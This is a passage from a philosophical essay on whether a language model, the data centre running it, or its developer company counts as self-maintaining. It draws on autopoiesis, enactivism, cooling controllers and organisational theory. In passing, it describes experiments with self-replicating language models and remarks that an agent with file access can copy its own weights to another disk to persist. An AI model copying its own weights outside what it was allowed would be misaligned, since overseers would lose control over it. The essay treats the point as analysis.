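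The conclusions get weaker as they get more general. Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies to anything that regulates, so finding that it applies to a particular system is uninformative. The important question is whether the beliefs attributed to the system change with the environment. The free energy principle provides a far richer kind of model, but only for systems that meet correspondingly stronger assumptions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test looks the most useful of these for deciding a disputed case, because it can give different answers for two things that both persist.

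These results also don't show which part of the system contains the model. Suppose a company stays solvent only because it forecasts demand correctly. Scrambling the link between its forecasts and its customers would bankrupt it, so the company has semantic information about its market. That information could be in a spreadsheet, in a manager's head or in the weights of a neural network.

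## Does an AI model maintain itself?

The narrowest of the four boundaries encloses only the model. Inside it are two candidates with little in common, the weights file and the running instance, and people call both "the model". Living things are dissipative, produce their own parts, and are precarious, meaning they run down unless they act. One can look for these three properties in each candidate.

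### The weights file

A weights file on an unplugged disk uses no energy. It persists much as a rock does, because very little happens to it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model might have a mind. They discuss a candidate more abstract than the file, the function that the architecture and weights define. They report the philosopher David Chalmers's objection that such a function need not exist in any machine and never changes. Unlike the file, which can be lost if its disk fails, something that cannot change cannot decay, so it has nothing to maintain.

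Using the model does not delay the failure of the disk that stores it, so someone will eventually have to move the file to a new one. The file is therefore perishable, but it is not precarious in the enactive sense, which applies to processes that would stop without one another's support. The file also did not produce itself, since the developer's training program set its numbers. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) contrasts training, which changes the weights but not the hardware, with the growth of an embryo, which builds its own body and boundary.

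Weights do need power once a chip has loaded them into fast memory. Operators usually leave them there indefinitely so that users don't have to wait for loading. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) measured how much power this takes on three types of Nvidia chip, varying the amount of occupied memory from nothing to between 40 and 72 gigabytes. Idle power rose by a fixed amount when a program opened a session on the chip, but didn't change with the amount of memory occupied. An idle chip with an open session therefore draws about the same power to stay ready for work, whether its memory holds a large model or none.

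### The running instance

An instance needs power the whole time it is computing. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) tested small language models on consumer hardware and found that the graphics chip drew 12 to 26 watts when idle and averaged 63 to 130 watts while answering prompts. Most of the heat therefore comes from the computing. The instance's activations and stored context are also lost soon after the power is cut, which is enough to make the instance dissipative.

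A chip running an AI model heats up, but it would also heat up if it were drawing a video game. Self-maintenance depends on whether the energy flow helps to keep itself going. A candle flame's heat keeps the flame burning, but a chip's heat doesn't help keep the model instance running and would soon shut the chip down without cooling.

The best argument for self-production concerns the instance's memory of the conversation. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes sets of numbers called keys and values and stores them in a cache, where it looks up relevant information when processing later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, uses 64,000 links to earlier positions when it processes its 101st token (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). Each link carries 128 numbers. They argue from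 this that a conversation is a single connected thing, contrary to the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next.

An instance produces the cache that its own next step depends on, but this is not closure of constraints, in which the lasting parts maintain one another. The cache depends on the weights and the chip, but neither of them depends on the cache. The instance also doesn't preserve the cache after writing it. The memory cells lose their charge within a fraction of a second unless they are refreshed, and the memory hardware refreshes them whether or not the model is computing. If the cache is lost, the serving software can recompute it from the transcript.

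An instance can also affect how long it lasts. It ends a reply by producing a marker that means "stop", and an instance stuck repeating a phrase can run until it reaches a limit that an engineer set. But a longer reply doesn't make the power supply or the chip more secure.

The instance is also hard to locate. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a physical instance, a particular piece of hardware running the model, from a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. In an example they take from Chalmers, servers in New York, Texas and California may each handle one step of the same conversation. A single chip also handles several conversations at once. Chalmers concludes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation.

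Being spread out in this way doesn't rule out self-maintenance. A hurricane also moves from place to place and keeps exchanging its air and water, but its own winds bring in the new air, whereas separate routing software moves a conversation from one server to another. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models lie dormant until a program calls them, with no thinking in the background, so nothing happens between messages. It adds that researchers often consider self-sustainability, meaning managing one's own flow of matter and energy, out of reach for digital agents.

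### Barandiaran and Almendros's three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, which a journal published in 2025, argue in detail that language models are not autonomous agents. They apply three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had set out in 2009:

- **Individuality:** the system produces itself, or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its environment.
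- **Normativity:** this process makes some things good for the system and others bad.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system regulates its dealings with the environment by those norms, and so is the source of what it does.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. Because it builds itself, sugar is good for it and chemicals that damage its membrane are bad for it. It swims towards the sugar.

ChatGPT fails the first condition, they argue, because people and their tools keep it in existence. They add that it is hard to say what the system in GPT is. It might be the input, which the software turns into a grid of numbers and passes through a long series of operations. It might be the transformer, the fixed set of operations that changes those numbers. Or it might be the hardware, which they describe as indifferent to what it is processing, and even to whether it is processing anything. The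 power measurements show that this is not literally true, since a chip draws several times more power when it is working. But it is true of the chip's upkeep, since a chip lasts no longer for running a language model than for running anything else.

Their difficulty in finding the system bears on individuality. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) restates the individuality condition as a requirement that the system, not an observer, set its boundary. Software may be especially bad at meeting this requirement. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) argues that describing something as a computation always involves choosing its states and boundary, and that the physical facts alone do not settle the choice. Beckmann and Butlin are less troubled by this and suggest starting from a pattern of activity, such as a conversation, and using it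 to identify the hardware. That may be a good way to find a mind, but a pattern that an observer can identify does not necessarily maintain itself.

The second condition involves precariousness. An organism degrades unless it does certain things, and Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT runs no such risk. Its goals come from outside, through a loss function, the formula that scores its errors in training. As evidence, they say that it never detects its own mistakes unprompted, though it can often find them when asked. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that language models cannot evaluate their outputs without external signals.

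This evidence is out of date, because models trained to reason at length now often catch and correct their own errors partway through, but the underlying argument doesn't depend on it. A bacterium that swims the wrong way can run out of food, whereas an instance that gets an answer wrong receives as much electricity as one that gets it right, even if a developer may eventually retire a model that makes too many mistakes.

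Barandiaran and Almendros think language models only partly fail the third condition. A prompt starts the model, which then passively produces an output. But that output becomes part of its next input, and the model can also use tools and stored notes to change what shapes its later output. The third condition is now the weakest part of their case, because agents can work for hours on one instruction.

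They also use the third condition to distinguish a system's actions from things that merely benefit it. A nurse who looks after someone in hospital serves that person's needs, but the care is the nurse's action, and the person receiving it is a patient rather than an agent. While the nurse brings meals, the patient's cells go on building proteins and closing wounds, so he still maintains himself even if, for a while, he is not an agent. By contrast, if technicians stop replacing the chips that a language model runs on, no process inside the model repairs or replaces them.

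Of the three conditions, only individuality and the part of normativity that concerns precariousness bear directly on self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that a system can individuate itself without a metabolism. In their view, a person's habits form a network that sustains itself because the person keeps acting on them. A deployed language model has learned something like habits from its training text, but using them does not strengthen them, because a conversation does not change the weights. A model that updated its weights as it worked would be harder to exclude on this ground. Other enactive writers have so far accepted the verdict, and *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), a study of how people talk with language models, takes it as a premise.

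### Seth's argument from autopoiesis

The neuroscientist Anil Seth reaches a similar conclusion in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), a paper on whether AI could be conscious. He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, partly because living systems are autopoietic, meaning that they produce themselves. He classes computers as allopoietic because, like car factories, they turn inputs into outputs and do not produce themselves.

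Seth also argues that an autopoietic system's identity cannot be separated from its activity. A neuron sends signals, but it is also a cell that has to keep itself intact, and Seth cites work suggesting that some apparently spontaneous firing helps prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. The same event may therefore both carry a signal and protect the cell. An artificial neuron in a language model is a number that a chip computes, and computing it does nothing to maintain the chip. A developer can move the whole network to another make of chip because the network plays no part in maintaining the first one.

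This describes existing computers well, but it doesn't show that every machine must be like them. Seth says only that human-designed systems are "generally" not autopoietic. He thinks synthetic biology comes closest to producing an exception, though researchers in that field have so far modified living cells rather than built them from scratch. He also leaves open the possibility of life not based on carbon. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner goes further, suggesting that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

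### A robot that fits its own parts

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replied to Seth in a blog post, *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), by describing a solar-powered robot that he thinks would qualify. It moves towards the light when its charge runs low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it loses power. When it detects a faulty part, it orders a new one, scans it for compatibility and swaps it for the damaged one. It has three main processors and can eject one that fails. It also checks its plastic shell for cracks and replaces the broken pieces.

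Schwitzgebel anticipates the objection that the robot doesn't make its own parts. He replies that humans can't make certain vitamins and amino acids either, and sometimes have them delivered. The robot could also do a little manufacturing, such as joining three pieces into a leg. Another objection is that living things renew themselves continuously. He answers that periodic replacement may be good enough. If it isn't, the robot could be put somewhere acidic, where it would have to keep coating its shell with lacquer.

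He sees no obstacle in principle to building this robot with ordinary engineering, and his case for the robot is convincing. Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis by the relations among a system's components, not by what the components are made of, so being made of silicon and plastic doesn't rule out autopoiesis. But the robot qualifies because it does much of its own repair work, which a language model on a server does not do. The robot would be a precedent for a language model only if someone gave the model an equivalent of the robot's arms.

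Schwitzgebel's other example is much closer to existing AI. He says one could argue that his desktop computer is already minimally autopoietic, since it draws power, checks itself for errors, updates its own software and repels viruses. It doesn't order new hardware, but it sometimes prompts him to get new parts. A commenter on the post proposes a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low and alerts its owner when a part needs replacing. The commenter adds that it could easily be made to order the part and stop cleaning until the owner fitted it.

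In these cases, a machine prompts a person to repair it. Getting help this way can be an effective survival strategy, as it is for babies, but a baby's cells also rebuild its body. The desktop's hardware has no comparable process, so a failing disk will eventually stop working if the owner ignores the error messages.

Schwitzgebel suggests that the self-maintaining system might be the computer's electrical configuration, with the hardware as its environment. In many computers, the software restarts programs that crash and restores damaged files, and some computers also detect and correct flipped bits in memory. So there is a pattern of charges that helps to preserve itself, at least while the power is on. But a running instance of a language model is only one part of that pattern, and it does none of this maintenance. The operating system and the memory hardware do it, as they would for a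 spreadsheet.

### Does dependence disqualify a language model?

Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a system can be alive without being independent. He is responding to the objection that language models cannot be alive because they rely on machines and code they did not make, a standard he says no known organism could meet. All organisms need energy, building blocks, space and suitable physics. Humans also need essential amino acids from their food and a mate to reproduce, and viruses rely entirely on their host's metabolism.

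He also built language models that reproduce. Each one outputs a text, its "genome", which is a program that trains a new model to output the same text. A sandbox, which Hintze calls the box, runs the program and then samples from the new model. The simplest ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes from each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. All the others contained a fatal error, such as a misspelt file name that prevented the box from finding the new model. When he added harmless comments to the genome, one model misspelt a word in a comment and its descendants inherited the mistake.

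Hintze compares the box to the physics and chemistry around a cell, because it applies the same rules to every genome and does not determine what the offspring will be. This is a fair defence of the claim that a language model can replicate, but replication is different from self-maintenance. Nothing in the experiment repairs the parent, and a line of copies can continue even if no member can maintain itself. An AI agent that copies its own weights to another disk, which Hintze notes is already possible, also replicates without repairing itself. But the copying helps its weights persist, so an agent with access to its own files comes closer to self-maintenance than one without, although it still relies on people to keep both disks running.

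He is right in his general reply that dependence alone proves nothing, and the definition of closure already allows for dependence. But he overlooks the difference between depending on supplies and relying on others for upkeep. Supplies are the energy and materials that come in from outside. Upkeep is the work of using them to repair or replace the parts that last. A human gets amino acids from food, and the body's own ribosomes assemble them into proteins. Electricity is likewise a supply for a language model. A technician who replaces a dead chip is doing upkeep, as is an engineer who copies the weights to a fresh disk.

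Two thought experiments distinguish self-maintenance from maintenance by others. In the first, supplies keep coming but nobody outside the system repairs it. In the second, supplies and any usual outside repairs continue, but the system's own activity stops.

| System | No outside repairs | Its own activity stops |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium in sugary water | Goes on rebuilding itself | Breaks down with food all around it |
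| Schwitzgebel's robot, with spare parts at the door | Fits the parts and carries on | Breaks down as the parts pile up |
| Weights file | Lasts until its disks fail | Lasts just as long, since it has no activity to stop |
| Running instance | Runs until its task ends or the hardware fails | Stays in memory while the power is on, and can resume later |

An AI model can survive a long pause, but that alone doesn't show that it fails to maintain itself, because bacterial spores can survive one too. A spore starts repairing itself again when it germinates, whereas a model instance that resumes goes back to producing text. Neither the model file nor the instance does anything about the failures that will eventually end it.

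The line between supplies and upkeep is not sharp. A new leg that arrives in one piece is a supply, but the factory that made it did most of the repair work. Someone with a transplanted kidney had a surgeon do a major repair, but he still maintains himself because his body carries out countless other repairs. So a system can hand over some of its upkeep and still count as maintaining itself, though no definition sets an exact limit. A language model is not a borderline case, because people and other machines do all the maintenance on its hardware and stored weights.

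### How much depends on definitions

Some of the disagreement comes from applying different standards to the same word. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes a strict enactivism, which ties autonomy to metabolic self-production, from a "soft" version that accepts synthetic forms of self-maintenance. Schwitzgebel's robot fails the strict standard because it doesn't make its materials, but it passes the soft one. More facts about the robot wouldn't settle which standard is correct.

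Hintze uses a looser sense again when he says that language models come close to being autopoietic. He argues that they already write code and training data for other language models, and that a file has a boundary, although he concedes that the model doesn't build it. But the model that writes the data is usually not the one trained on it. If anything is producing itself here, it is a succession of models, along with the people and companies that train them.

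The choice of standard makes much less difference to the weights file and the instance. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building artificial life out of language-model agents, requires only that an agent's own activity contribute to its continued existence. An ordinary chatbot's weights file and instances do not meet even this permissive test, unless the cache or the money users pay for its answers counts as a contribution. The cache keeps a conversation coherent but does not keep it running. The money is a more serious possibility, but it goes to a company, which decides how to spend it.

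## Does a data centre with a model in it maintain itself?

A chip does not cool itself, but a data centre has sensors, pumps and fans that keep thousands of chips at a safe temperature, and batteries that take over when the grid fails. Treated as one system, the model and its serving infrastructure therefore do some of the upkeep that the model alone does not. Korecki and Carissimo go further and argue that the data centre is, in many cases, the AI's body, and that people who call AI disembodied have overlooked it.

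### The data centre as a body

Korecki and Carissimo compare a data centre's walls to a cell membrane, since both separate an inside from an outside and control what gets in. They compare its cooling to homeostasis, an organism's regulation of its own internal state. They add that its parts wear out and are replaced one by one, much as a body recycles old cells. After enough years, none of the original parts may be left, which raises the old puzzle of whether it is still the same data centre.

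The cooling comparison is the best of these, because equipment inside the building does the regulating. The membrane comparison is weaker, because a cell makes its own membrane, whereas builders put up a data centre's walls and the servers don't repair them. The comparison with cell replacement leaves out that a body's own cells divide to make new ones, while a data centre's new parts come from a factory and a person usually fits them.

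Korecki and Carissimo concede that a data centre cannot, for now, reproduce without people, and they wonder whether this makes it a parasite or a partner. The concession does little to weaken their case for self-maintenance, because a system can maintain itself without being able to reproduce, as a mule does when its cuts heal.

A more damaging objection is that any data centre can run any program. They say an antelope's mind runs only on an antelope, whereas a language model can run in Utah today and in orbit tomorrow. They call this the many-body problem. An animal's nervous system works to keep that animal alive, but they find no explicit link between what a data centre computes and its upkeep. They do see an indirect link, because a data centre has to close if nobody will pay for its computing. That link depends on customers and accounts outside the building.

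They also suggest that data centres might count as a single planet-wide entity because they are in constant contact. This would settle which body belongs to which model, but the larger entity would need just as many people to repair it.

### One cooling loop, step by step

Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), describe how one of Google's large data centres cools its server floor:

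1. The servers turn electricity into heat and blow hot air into a "hot aisle" behind them.
2. Air handling units draw in the hot air and pass it over pipes of cold water. The water takes up the heat, and the cooled air flows into the "cold aisle" in front of the servers.
3. The warmed water goes to a chiller and to evaporative cooling towers, which cool it and send it back.
4. Sensors along the racks measure the temperature of the cold aisle, and the difference in air pressure between the two aisles.
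5. A controller compares the readings with their targets. If the aisle is too warm, it speeds up the fans or opens the water valves wider, and the temperature falls again.

Most data centres leave the last step to simple devices called PID controllers. A PID controller responds to the current size of the gap between a reading and its target, the gap's accumulated total and how fast it is changing. It has no forecast and no map of the room. Like the thermostat in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, it has a model of its surroundings only in the weak sense that an observer can interpret its states as beliefs.

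The weakness of these controllers is that each one manages a single air handling unit. Some units can end up running flat out while others do very little. To coordinate them, Lazic and colleagues gave the controller an explicit model of the floor:

x[t] = Σₖ Aₖ x[t−k] + Σₖ Bₖ u[t−k] + C d[t−1]

Here x stands for the temperatures and pressures to be predicted, u for the fan speeds and valve openings, and d for disturbances, which are conditions that affect the floor but that the controller cannot change. The program learns the numbers in A, B and C from data. Each time step is 30 seconds, and the sums run over the last five steps. The controller uses the equation to find the sequence of settings that would keep conditions near their targets at the lowest cost. It applies only the first setting, then repeats the calculation 30 seconds later.

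The real physics is not linear, but this approximation was good enough to control the floor's cooling after being trained on three hours of random adjustments within safe limits. A model trained on a week of records from the old PID controllers did worse. When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, its power and water costs were about 7% higher. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records showed little of what happens when a fan speeds up.

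This loop needs information about the disturbances that affect it. Lazic and colleagues list two: the servers' power use, which indicates how much heat they give off, and the temperature of the incoming water. These vary with the weather, the time of day and how busy the servers are. Keeping the electricity on is a separate task. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply that may combine the grid, on-site renewable sources and batteries that bridge interruptions, so whatever controls it needs information about the grid and the charge in the batteries. A model of the surroundings that served the building's upkeep would therefore cover heat, weather and power, but it could leave out nearly everything that people ask a language model about, such as French grammar or the capital of Peru.

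A footnote in Lazic and colleagues' paper is also relevant to the free energy principle. They assume that conditions at one spot on the floor depend directly only on nearby sensors and controls, and note that these neighbours form a Markov blanket. If a few metres of aisle have a Markov blanket, having one isn't enough to make the whole data centre a self-maintaining system.

### When a learned model does the cooling

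In 2016 Google reported that neural networks had cut the energy it used for cooling by 40%, though according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), the claim later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. That early system made recommendations, but by 2018 Google was moving towards letting the system control the cooling itself, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018). If operators have to act on each recommendation, the control loop includes them, which affects where the system's boundary lies.

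A commercial data centre in China provides a better-documented case. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the site's past operating records because trial and error on live equipment was too risky. Every few minutes, the network takes in about 80 values, including temperatures and humidity in the aisles, the state of the cooling units, the temperature of their incoming water and the servers' power use. It computes an internal representation of the room from these values and uses it to predict what will happen next. A second part of the system chooses the fan speeds and valve openings, and its training rewarded it for saving energy without letting the room overheat.

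The system ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024, in two server rooms with 10 or 11 cooling units each. Relative to the servers' energy use, the cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy than under PID control, with no safety violations. The system mostly ran the fans more slowly and opened the valves slightly wider. Since a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, slowing it by 10% saves about 27% of its power.

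Here, learned representations do serve the building's upkeep. Zhan and colleagues built the layout of the sensors and cooling units into the network, and its predictions got worse when they removed that layout. So the network's success depended partly on how well it represented the room.

It is harder to argue that the building needed these representations to survive. The PID controllers had also kept the cold aisles below their limit of 25°C. In one room, the cooling units' electricity use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' use to between 3.4% and 3.7%, a saving of at most about 1% of the servers' electricity. These figures leave out the chillers and cooling towers. Ueltzhöffer argues that tight energy margins create pressure to predict. That would apply to a data centre with barely enough power or cold water, but this one could keep running despite the waste.

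### A chatbot in the same building

Suppose the servers in one of these rooms run a chatbot. In Lazic and colleagues' equation, the chatbot would appear only in d, as part of the servers' power use. If the operator replaced it with video-editing software that drew the same power at the same times, the cooling system would respond the same way.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test distinguishes the two networks. Scrambling the correlation between the cooling network's readings and the actual temperatures would make fans slow down in hot aisles, and servers would start shutting down. If someone scrambled what the chatbot has learned about Paris, users would get wrong answers about Paris, but the room would stay at the same temperature. Customers might eventually leave, but that counts as damage only if the system includes the building's income.

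The contrast doesn't depend on the type of network. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test of controllers for liquid cooling, includes language models among the controllers. If a language model did this job in a real data centre, its representations of coolant temperatures and valves would help keep the building running, but its representation of Paris would not. The arguments about self-maintaining systems therefore have to apply to particular representations rather than to a whole network.

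### Mortal computation

The chatbot and the building are so loosely connected because digital software can move. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, named the alternative "mortal computation", in which the learned numbers, or weights, work only on the hardware they were learned on and are lost when it fails. This could happen with analogue chips that store each weight as an electrical property of a physical component. No two components are exactly alike, so a network trained on one chip would adapt to that chip's quirks, and its weights would be of little use on another.

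Ordinary computation is "immortal" by comparison. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), Kleiner traces this to the instruction set, a fixed list of operations that every chip of a given type can carry out. A program refers only to this list, which doesn't specify how much energy each operation uses, so the program runs on any chip that follows the list. Kleiner notes that nobody has yet defined mortal computation except as computation that is not immortal.

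Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, want AI researchers to move in this direction, partly to save energy. They say that in present computers, moving data between separate memory chips and the processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic, and a machine that computes inside its memory avoids most of that energy use. Their other reason, which is closer to self-maintenance, is that intelligent behaviour is closely tied to surviving in an environment that could destroy the system. They describe a living thing's existence as the continual upkeep of its own boundary.

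A mortal language model would leave fewer choices about boundaries. It would have no weights file that could outlive the machine, and nobody could run a thousand instances of it in different cities. To get a second one, an engineer would have to train another machine, perhaps on the first one's answers. Korecki and Carissimo's many-body problem would not arise, since the model would have only one body. Cooling the chip would also preserve what the model had learned, whereas copies of today's language models remain elsewhere if a data centre burns down.

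But a mortal system doesn't necessarily maintain itself. An oil painting can't outlast its canvas, yet it does nothing to preserve it. A mortal chip that answered questions while technicians kept it powered and cool would do nothing to preserve itself either. If it had learned from text, its representations would still be about whatever the text was about. The chip would come closer to Ororbia and Friston's idea if its own computing also controlled the cooling it depended on, but we would still have to decide whether the pumps and the power supply were part of its body.

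### Who carries out the repairs?

Cooling slows the wear on a chip but doesn't reverse it. Lazic and colleagues' cooling controller avoids sudden changes of fan speed and valve position, because these can wear out the equipment. If such a controller runs on servers in the same building, the fans protect its chips from heat and it protects the fans from wear. This is the nearest thing to closure of constraints in the cooling loop, although neither the controller nor the fans can replace the other when it breaks.

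Microsoft's Natick project sealed servers in a capsule under the sea and ran them for two years without repairs. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate in comparable buildings on land. One explanation is the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere, and another is that nobody was there to knock a cable loose. Software moved work from failed servers to healthy ones, but the failed servers stayed off until the capsule came up. The capsule did not rebuild itself, and over a longer period the failures would have added up.

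On land, part of the repair process is now automatic. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time between failures at 15 to 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 graphics chips. It describes a neural network that Google uses to diagnose faulty machines. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine out of service, and a set of tests runs for hours. The network then identifies the faulty part from more than 100 replaceable ones and prescribes a repair, which may be as simple as taking the part out and putting it back. A technician carries out the repair, and the tests start again. If several attempts fail, expert technicians take over the diagnosis. The system reduced downtime by 18.3% on machines with graphics chips and by 16.1% on those with Google's own AI chips.

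Like the cooling network, this network is a learned model used for upkeep, but it represents the machines themselves. If we draw the system's boundary around the data centre, a broken cable is part of the system, so an argument that the data centre must model its surroundings doesn't apply to this network. The cable would be part of the surroundings if we drew the boundary around the diagnostic program instead.

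Robots may eventually replace the technicians. Microsoft already uses the term "self-maintaining system" for equipment whose software directs robots to do maintenance and repairs, but it expects a whole data centre that works this way to be many years away. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. Techstrong IT adds that the robots still need human supervision and can be slower than people.

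Plans for data centres in orbit show roughly how much equipment maintenance needs when no staff are on site. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates 50 to 75 tonnes of hardware per megawatt. In a one-megawatt cluster, about 9 to 16 tonnes of that would be maintenance equipment, spare parts and a reserve unit. Robots would do the routine work, some would have to rescue other robots, and people would deal with rare failures. Such a data centre would resemble Schwitzgebel's robot and have an equally good claim to maintain itself.

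Present data centres don't reach that point unless the boundary also includes the technicians, who don't fit closure of constraints very well as individuals. A technician who loses this job can find another, so he doesn't depend on the data centre the way an enzyme depends on its cell, though his post does. The post also depends on the managers, buyers and accountants who created it, pay the wages, order the spare parts and decide which machines are worth repairing. Once the boundary includes them too, it encloses a company, though not necessarily the one that trained the model.

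## Does the company that develops the model maintain itself?

A company can arrange the repairs that a data centre cannot arrange for itself, and it replaces its own managers. Some banks and breweries have lasted for centuries this way. The boundary around the developer company therefore looks like the most promising one considered so far. But theorists have argued for decades about whether an organisation can produce itself as a cell does. Even if a company can, the model's weights may not be among the parts it depends on.

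### Can an organisation produce itself?

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that organisations maintain themselves. In *Organisation and Decision*, published posthumously in German in 2000, he treats an organisation as a network of decisions that produce further decisions. If a board decides to open an office, someone has to decide who will run it, and that person then decides whom to hire. Each decision rests on earlier ones and leaves something to be decided later. Once no decision leads to another, the organisation has ceased to exist, even if its buildings remain and its former staff still meet.

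On this account, the staff belong to the organisation's environment, along with the desks and the electricity, and are not parts of the organisation itself. The organisation determines who counts as a member by hiring and dismissing people, and in that sense it draws its own boundary.

Maturana, who had introduced autopoiesis with living cells in mind, resisted this use of it. He objected that people produce communications by speaking and listening, and that communications don't produce one another. A theory that treats people as part of the environment therefore leaves out the only things in a company that produce anything. Varela also wanted to reserve the word for systems whose parts literally produce one another, and thought that institutions had a looser kind of autonomy.

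The systems theorist John Mingers, in *Self-Producing Systems* (1995), asked what the components of a self-producing organisation are, what produces them, and where the boundary lies. For a cell, the answers are molecules, chemical reactions and the membrane, but the questions are harder to answer for a company. If its components are people, the company doesn't produce them. If they are decisions, it is hard to see how one decision produces another without a person in between. Its members also leave work each day and belong to other groups, such as families and unions, so they don't enclose the company as a membrane encloses a cell.

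These objections are strong reasons not to call a company autopoietic in the original sense, but weaker reasons to deny that it maintains itself. Closure of constraints, in which lasting parts depend on one another for their upkeep, doesn't require the parts to make one another out of raw matter. A company's lasting parts include its posts, procedures and contracts. When the post of accountant falls vacant, people in other posts advertise it and interview the applicants, and the new accountant may later help to replace one of them.

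A company can also end itself on purpose, because its directors can vote to close a healthy business. It doesn't have to make its own survival a goal, either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board, so whether Anthropic replaces its own directors depends partly on whether the trust counts as part of Anthropic.

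### Language models as decision programmes

In Luhmann's theory, a decision programme is a rule or goal that settles in advance which decisions an organisation can make. It can be conditional, as when a bank refuses loans to applicants below a certain income, or it can set a target and leave the means open. *When programmes disagree about programmes* (Roth and Lien, 2026) argues that one can understand language models as decision programmes that organisations shape and run. A model's output matters to a company's self-production only when later decisions build on it. If a manager interviews the five applicants whom a model ranked highest, the ranking has become part of how the company produces its next decisions.

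As an illustration, Roth and Lien showed ChatGPT and Gemini a poem written as computer code, in which a program throws an object called "love", has no instructions for handling it, and crashes. They then gave each model the other's interpretation. Gemini defended a romantic reading and ChatGPT a technical one, and instead of converging, each began to argue in the role the other had assigned to it. Roth and Lien compare this with lenders whose rules adapt to another firm's credit scores.

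Roth and Lien don't treat the exchange as a test, since they chose what to pass on and introduced the theory themselves. Both models classed themselves as allopoietic when prompted, but Roth and Lien rightly don't count this as independent support. They leave open whether exchanges between programmes always belong to the organisations that run them or could become self-producing.

If an AI model serves as a decision programme, it can be deeply involved in a company's self-production without maintaining itself, because a programme is something an organisation uses and can revise. The company need not have made the model. A bank that bases its lending on Claude uses it as a decision programme, just as Anthropic might.

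### From weights to wages and back

Unlike the bank, a developer also depends on income from selling the model. The weights shape the model's answers, customers pay for the answers, the developer uses the money to buy power and keep staff, and the staff preserve the weights. Most of these steps depend partly on parties outside the company.

| Link | Whom it runs through outside the company | Does it hold? |
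|---|---|---|
| Weights shape answers | Data-centre operators, who keep the chips running | Yes, for every answer |
| Answers bring payment | Customers, and cloud platforms that resell the model | Yes, as long as customers want to buy |
| Payment buys power and computing | Utilities, chip makers and cloud companies | Yes, if sales cover the bill; otherwise investors or lenders must help |
| Payment keeps staff | Employees, who could work elsewhere | Yes, on the same condition |
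| Staff preserve the weights | Often a cloud company that stores the files | Yes, for as long as the company wants that model |

The weights, the company's jobs and its contracts are constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense, but answers and payments are not, because they do not persist. The weights depend on the jobs because the engineers who hold them keep copying the files. If wages come out of sales, the jobs also depend on the weights, because the jobs last only while the company can pay people to do them, and the weights help determine how much customers will pay.

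Customers are part of the company's environment, but relying on them doesn't rule out self-maintenance. A bacterium's flagellum also acts on the outside world. It moves the cell towards sugar that the cell did not make, and the sugar provides energy for rebuilding the flagellum. Money plays much the same role for the company. It doesn't repair anything itself, but people inside the company can use it to get repairs done.

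A company is less like a self-maintaining cell when outsiders do its repairs. If Anthropic pays Amazon and an Amazon technician replaces a chip, Amazon has done the maintenance. Similarly, a cell that gave a neighbouring cell sugar in exchange for rebuilding its enzymes would look more like one partner in a partnership than a system that maintains itself.

The same reasoning helps with the power station, which helps to maintain the system but gets only money in return. A payment is a supply, because the station can spend it only once and its own staff do the repairs. A 20-year contract to buy the station's output, however, is a constraint on the station's upkeep, because it directs money to the station every month and remains in force after each payment. The case for placing a power station inside the boundary is therefore stronger if it has such a contract than if it sells to any buyer.

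The weights can also contribute to upkeep without going through customers, because developers use their own models to write software. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", by which he means AI that improves AI. A model does a little of its own upkeep when it fixes a bug in the software that backs up its weights, but work on better AI mostly benefits the next model.

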